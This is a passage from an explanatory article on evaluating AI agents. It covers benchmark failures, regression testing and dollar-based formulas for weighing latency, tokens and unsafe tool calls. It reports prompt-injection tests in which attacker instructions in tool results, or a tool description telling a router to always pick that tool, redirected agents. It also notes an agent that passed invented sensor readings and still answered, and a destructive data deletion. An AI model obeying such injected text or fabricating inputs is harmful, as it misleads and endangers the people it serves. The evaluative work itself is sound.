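| gpt-4.1-mini | 12 of 18 | 58 of 81 | 32.3 | 25.5 s | $0.02 |
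| gpt-4.1 | 7 of 18 | 44 of 81 | 17.8 | 12.3 s | $0.05 |

Opus had a perfect score on the main tasks but failed 11% of the reworded ones. These results are consistent, because 18 tries without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 15%. All nine of its errors were on one task, in which five welds had nearly identical wear scores and the agent had to apply a tie-breaking rule.

In a separate set of 72 attempts, the researchers replayed the record of every tool call to find out why 15 attempts failed. In ten of those failures, the agent never read the weld that decided the answer. In four, it had the right value but gave the wrong weld. In the last, o4-mini kept passing invented sensor readings to a tool that takes no arguments, received an error each time, and still gave an answer.

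Nine of the 15 failures had the same cause in the interface. The agent had to load a weld before reading it, and every reading came from the weld it had loaded last. The two GPT-4.1 models often loaded all eight in a row, read only the eighth, and named the first on the list. When the researchers turned off parallel calls, gpt-4.1's score rose from 25 of 60 to 60 of 60. A developer who saw only the original scores would probably have replaced the model instead of changing that setting.

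Tools that name the weld in every call might prevent the problem while still allowing parallel calls, and the researchers are now testing this. Their results come from one machine and from models that are no longer the newest. The tools only read data, so the study doesn't measure unsafe changes. A short script could also have answered all six questions exactly, so a script is a sensible choice for any question that comes up every day in a factory.

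### When results expire

The welding scores apply to the models as their providers served them in July 2026. Some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models running because newer ones had broken their agents. OpenRouter finds that the same model can score differently depending on which company hosts it. The tests with merged tools and reworded requests show that a new prompt or tool definition can matter just as much.

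Benchmarks change too. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, which tests work in a computer terminal, removed eight tasks and corrected 19, partly because the latest models always solved some of them. Its scores aren't comparable with those from earlier versions.

The shop should therefore keep its own set of tasks and rerun it after every change to the model, the prompt or the tools. Such a regression test should record

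- the exact model version, its host, the date, and settings such as parallel calls
- the full prompt, the tool definitions, and the version and step limits of the harness
- the starting data, any injected faults, and the model that plays the customer
- every call, with its arguments, result and duration
- the final data, including any change that the user hadn't authorized
- the result of each separate try, with its tokens, price and total delay

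With only the final scores, the shop could see that a new version does worse but not why. From the call records, it could also spot an agent that still gives the right answers but has started making unnecessary changes.

A small regression test detects only large drops in success. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 95% to 90%, the shop needs about 430 independent tries with each version. With 50 tries per version, the success rate would have to fall to about 75% for the shop to have the same chance of noticing.

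## How can latency, context and unsafe calls be weighed together?

A regression test can show that a new version of the shop's agent makes fewer unsafe calls but takes longer and uses more tokens. To decide whether the new version is better, the shop can convert everything to dollars:

cost per task = *aN* + *vt* + *F*(1 − *s*) + *qL*

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *a* is the price per token; *t* is the delay in seconds and *v* is the value of a second; *s* is the success rate and *F* is the cost of a failure; and *q* is the probability of an unsafe call and *L* is the loss it causes. If a task has several risky calls, the last term is the sum of each call's probability of being unsafe times the loss it would cause. Zhang and colleagues point out that expected losses add up this way even if the errors aren't independent.

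The formula has no separate term for context. Its first term covers the price of the tokens, but a crowded context can also make the agent slower and less accurate. The formula accounts for those effects only if the shop measures delay and success on tasks as long as its real ones.

### When do the checks pay?

Suppose the shop compares its agent with and without a set of checks. All the figures are invented:

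| | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 15,000 | 18,000 |
| Delay | 20 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Success rate | 93% | 92% |
| Unsafe calls | 1 in 20,000 tasks | 1 in 200,000 tasks |
| Token cost, at $3 per million | 4.5 cents | 5.4 cents |
| Time cost, at $0.001 per second | 2.0 cents | 4.5 cents |
| Failure cost, at $0.50 each | 3.5 cents | 4.0 cents |
| Total before unsafe calls | 10.0 cents | 13.9 cents |

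The checks add 3.9 cents per task, or $7,800 over 200,000 tasks. Over the same number of tasks, they prevent nine of the ten expected unsafe calls. They therefore pay if an unsafe call loses more than $7,800 / 9, or about $870. In general,

break-even loss = extra cost per task / reduction in *q*

A mistaken $60 refund is far below that, and a leaked customer database is probably far above it. The break-even loss changes a lot with the inputs:

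| Change to the example | Extra cost per task | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 cents | $870 |
| Nobody is waiting, so time is free | 1.4 cents | $310 |
| An employee waits, at $60 an hour | 43.1 cents | $9,570 |
| Tokens cost $30 per million | 12.0 cents | $2,670 |
| A failure costs $20 | 23.4 cents | $5,200 |
| Unsafe calls are ten times as common in both versions | 3.9 cents | $87 |
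| The checks prevent a third of unsafe calls | 3.9 cents | $2,340 |

The value assigned to time matters most. A price of $0.001 per second is only $3.60 an hour, which may be reasonable for a customer who can do something else while waiting but too low for an employee who has to watch the screen.

A tenfold reduction in unsafe calls is also optimistic. In *RAIL Guard* (2026), checking agents' actions before they ran cut the rate of unsafe tool calls by about a third, from 10.6% to 7.1%. Task completion stayed between 34% and 38%, so the checks did little to harm it.

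### What the gateway study's weights imply

Rai's gateway study, which compared plain MCP with code mode and routers, ranked the designs by a utility score:

*U* = success − 0.01 × (tokens / 1,000) − 0.002 × seconds

With these weights, either 100,000 tokens or 500 seconds cancels out one success. At $3 per million tokens, 100,000 tokens cost 30 cents, so a completed task is worth 30 cents under this formula and an hour of waiting costs $2.16. Thirty cents may be reasonable for a simple lookup, but it is very low for a job that would take an employee ten minutes.

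Nemotron with plain MCP completed 36% of its tasks but used so many tokens that its average utility was −0.404, lower than the zero an agent would score by doing nothing. But at $3 per million tokens, and ignoring delay, it would be worth running if a completed task were worth more than about 62 cents.

Rai chose the weights before seeing the results for the designs with routers, and also tried four other sets of weights. Code mode beat plain MCP for Qwen and Nemotron under all five sets. For Gemma, code mode's advantage of 0.118 became a disadvantage of 0.099 when the weight on delay was ten times higher, because a few scripts ran for a very long time. Neither Gemma difference was statistically significant.

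The formula has no term for harm. In the invented example, the agent scores 0.74 without checks (0.93 − 0.15 − 0.04) and 0.65 with them (0.92 − 0.18 − 0.09), whether an unsafe call loses $10 or $10 million. To reverse the ranking, the formula would need a penalty for an unsafe call as large as the value of 2,000 completed tasks.

Rai also ran a small security test, which the utility score doesn't include. The Qwen agent read tool results containing an attacker's instructions in 108 runs per design. The attacks succeeded in 14.8% of runs with plain MCP, 9.3% with code mode, and none with code mode combined with a router. Code mode alone had a slightly higher utility score than the combination (0.940 vs. 0.916). If one real task in 100 contained such an attack, the combination would rank first as long as the harm from one successful attack outweighed the benefit of 26 completed tasks.

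This is weak evidence for routers as a defense, since the test had only six tasks. The router helped mainly by hiding the tools the attacker wanted to use. A router can also be attacked. When one tool's description contained an instruction to always select that tool, a router based on a prompted language model offered it to the agent in all 39 tasks.

### A price for irrecoverable outcomes

Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?*, propose a formula that does include harm. It gives the cost of a single action:

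cost = *λ*₁ × latency + *λ*₂ × spending + *λ*₃ × context tokens + *λ*_risk × P(irrecoverable outcome)

The agent takes the action only if the expected benefit, minus penalties for latency, context use, spending and the risk of an unsafe call, is at least as high as the value of the alternative, such as giving its current best answer. It makes sense to penalize context use separately from spending, because cached tokens are cheap but still take up room in the context window.

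The last term is cruder than *qL* because it gives every irrecoverable outcome the same weight, so an unneeded email would count as much as a leaked customer database. A reversible harmful action would count as zero, even though the deletion at PocketOS disrupted car rentals for a day before Railway recovered the data. The shop would do better to give each outcome its own loss.

Liu and colleagues, who trained a small model to signal when agents should step back, use an even narrower penalty. It applies only to irreversible actions taken without the required authorization, so a mistaken payment that someone had approved would not increase it.

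### For and against a single score

A single score lets a company choose between a cheap agent that makes many mistakes and an expensive one that makes few. Zellinger and Thomson (2025) argue in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* that a chart of accuracy against price can't settle that choice. They set the price of an error at the payment that would exactly compensate the company for it. This forces the company to state what an error costs instead of leaving the figure as an unstated assumption.

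The company often doesn't need an exact price, because the same option may be best across a wide range of prices. Zellinger and Thomson recommend finding the best option for each range. When they ignored delay, the reasoning models they tested in 2025 on hard mathematics problems became the better choice once an error cost more than 20 cents. (The paper's abstract puts this at 1 cent.) A company that knows only that an error costs between $5 and $500 could therefore choose the reasoning models. With time priced at $10 a minute, the threshold rose to about $100, which is within the company's range, so it would need a better estimate.

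Such estimates can leave out most of the harm. Zellinger and Thomson price an error in medical diagnosis at $333 by multiplying the cost of a lawsuit, $500,000, by the chance that an error leads to one, which they put at one in 1,500. This covers what the provider loses in lawsuits, but not the harm to the 1,499 patients who don't sue for every one who does.

Default weights can be even harder to justify. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gives cost, latency, task success, assurance and reliability a default weight of 0.2 each, although it suggests other weights for finance and customer service. It also scales cost and latency relative to the best and worst agents in the comparison. If three agents cost $0.31, $2.87 and $5.12, the middle one gets a cost score of 0.47 out of 1, but removing the most expensive agent lowers this to zero. An agent's rank can therefore depend on which other agents the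 tester includes.

A single score also lets small savings outweigh a serious danger. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) describes an agent that picks the sequence of tool calls with the lowest total of steps plus a risk penalty. At one recommended setting, a high-risk tool adds as much to the total as five extra steps. No sequence in the benchmark had more than six steps, so this penalty was enough to make the agent prefer any safe sequence. In a longer task, the same agent would use the dangerous tool if that saved six steps. The operator can raise the penalty, and the paper suggests a higher one for a finance agent than for a personal assistant.

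Dollar amounts allow the same kind of exchange. A $10 million loss with a probability of one in a billion has an expected cost of 1 cent, about the price of 3,300 tokens. This is a fair exchange for a company that can absorb the loss. The same loss would bankrupt a shop worth $1 million, so the shop can't rely on an average over a billion tasks.

The probability of an unsafe call may also be little more than a guess. After 6,000 independent test runs without an unsafe call, the true rate could still be as high as one in 2,000. At a loss of $870 per unsafe call, that rate would add an average of 44 cents per task, about three times all the other costs of the agent with checks.

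In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) measure the worst outcomes instead of the average. Suppose one task in 20,000 loses $10,000 and the others lose nothing. The average loss is 50 cents per task, but the average over the worst 1% of tasks is $50. Their system, TAS, gives more weight to worse outcomes and compares the weighted risk with a risk budget for the whole task. A risky early step leaves less of the budget for later steps.

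TAS reduced the success rate of attacks through outside content from 45.5% to 14.0% on Llama3-70B, an old model. Attacks placed directly in the prompt still succeeded 43.5% of the time, so the budget did not reliably stop attacks. TAS estimates risk by sampling possible outcomes, and a small sample will almost always miss an outcome that occurs once in 20,000 tasks.

### Separate measures and hard limits

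In AFT-Bench, Wang reports five separate results for each interface: how well the agent finds the right tools, how often it recovers, how safe its changes are, how accurate its final reports are, and how much context it uses. Wang keeps them separate because different features fix different failures and companies value the results differently. Separate results show what a design improves, but they identify a winner only if one design is at least as good as the others on every measure. In the invented example, the agent without checks is better on tokens, delay and success but worse on unsafe calls, so the shop still has to choose between the two agents.

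A hard limit gives it a rule for choosing:

minimize *aN* + *vt* + *F*(1 − *s*), subject to *q* ≤ *q*_max

If the shop allows at most one unsafe call in 100,000 tasks, only the agent with checks qualifies. If it allows one in 10,000, both qualify, and the agent without checks is the better choice because it is cheaper. Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a hard constraint for the same reason they leave it out of their reliability score. However, their safety measure is itself an average that multiplies the rate of violations by their severity, so an agent with severe violations in 1% of tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as one with minor violations in 4%.

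A limit implies a price for preventing an unsafe call. A shop that adopts the checks to meet its limit pays about $870 for each unsafe call they prevent. Zellinger and Thomson likewise assume that every set of prices has a matching set of limits that leads to the same choice. The shop can use the implied price to check whether its limit makes sense. A limit that meant paying $5 million to prevent a mistaken $60 refund would be too strict.

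*CAPO* (Dong, Pryzant and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that explicit limits work better than fixed weights for meeting several requirements at once. The researchers automatically rewrote the prompts of customer-service agents, with separate limits on extra tool calls, requests for a human agent and prompt length. After each round, their method raised the weight on any limit that the best prompts still broke and lowered the weight on limits they met easily. It met all the limits in all six combinations of model and task type, compared with one for methods with fixed weights and none for a method that ranked prompts without weights.

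Meeting the limits sometimes lowered accuracy. On airline tasks, GPT-5.1 broke two limits and completed 55% of tasks with the original prompt, but met all the limits and completed 45% with the new one. These results contradict Dong and colleagues' own claim that accuracy never fell below the original prompt's. They set no limit on harm, and warn that the method doesn't replace hard safeguards for irreversible actions.

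Stricter safety rules can greatly reduce task success. In *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026), the strictest of five sets of rules prevented 68% of violations but cut task success from 35.6% to 6.7%. The second strictest prevented 60% and left success at 13.3%, about twice as high.

Some researchers keep a single score but limit how much good results elsewhere can offset poor safety. *AgentAudit* (2026) caps an agent's score at 30 out of 100 if it does very badly on security or on two other critical measures. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) multiplies the completion score by the safety score, so an agent can't make up for frequent violations by finishing more tasks.

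Multiplying the scores gives little weight to rare disasters. If the safety score were the share of tasks without an unsafe call, the agent without checks would get 0.93 × 0.99995 and the agent with checks 0.92 × 0.999995. The agent without checks would still score higher, however much damage an unsafe call did.

### Research, coding and payments

The best choice depends on what the agent can damage. Suppose the same checks, with the same effects on tokens, delay, success and unsafe calls, are available for three agents. The prices and losses are again invented:

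| | Read-only research agent | Coding agent with version control | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of time | $60 an hour | $0 | $3.60 an hour |
| Cost of a failure | $5 | $10 | $20 |
| Average loss from an unsafe call | $100 | $510 | $50,000 |
| Extra cost of the checks per task | 47.6 cents | 10.9 cents | 23.4 cents |
| Expected loss avoided per task | 0.5 cents | 2.3 cents | $2.25 |
| Break-even loss | $10,570 | $2,420 | $5,200 |

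The research agent can't change any data, and an employee is waiting for its answer, so a single score for accuracy, time and tokens is enough for most of its work. The developer can also tell the agent the penalty for each search. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), doing so raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score by 0.154, with a penalty of 0.05 per call. The new runs also benefited from fixes to the output format, but format failures and cut-off answers had affected only about 5% of the earlier runs. If the agent reads confidential files, the shop should limit where it can send requests, because its searches could leak the files and a leak could easily cost more than $10,570.

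The coding agent works overnight, so nobody waits for it. The average loss of $510 assumes that a programmer can undo 99 out of 100 unsafe calls in ten minutes, for $10 each, while the hundredth damages a live system and costs $50,000. In Zhai and colleagues' terms, most of the agent's actions have an exact inverse at a small cost. Checking every task would cost almost five times as much as it would save. But the rare call that version control can't reverse accounts for 98% of the expected loss. The shop should therefore put a hard limit on the agent's access to live systems and minimize cost for its work inside the repository.

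For the payments agent, the checks save almost ten times what they cost. They would still be worth their cost if they prevented only 10% of unsafe calls, so a rough estimate of how well they work is enough. The shop also needs to know roughly how often the agent makes unsafe payments, and confirming a rate below one in 200,000 would take about 600,000 runs without an unsafe payment.

A limit on the size of the loss is much easier to verify. The payment system could reject any payment by the agent above $500, and any that would take its total for the day above $2,000. The shop could test both rules with a few calls, and the agent could then lose at most $2,000 a day through payments, however often it was wrong. POLAR, which Kang and colleagues built to look for a way to undo each call, similarly keeps a yes-or-no gate separate from a running total of losses. Payments above $500 would go through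 the checks and a person. For smaller payments, the possible loss is far less than the break-even loss of $5,200, so the shop could leave out the extra checks and choose the cheapest design.
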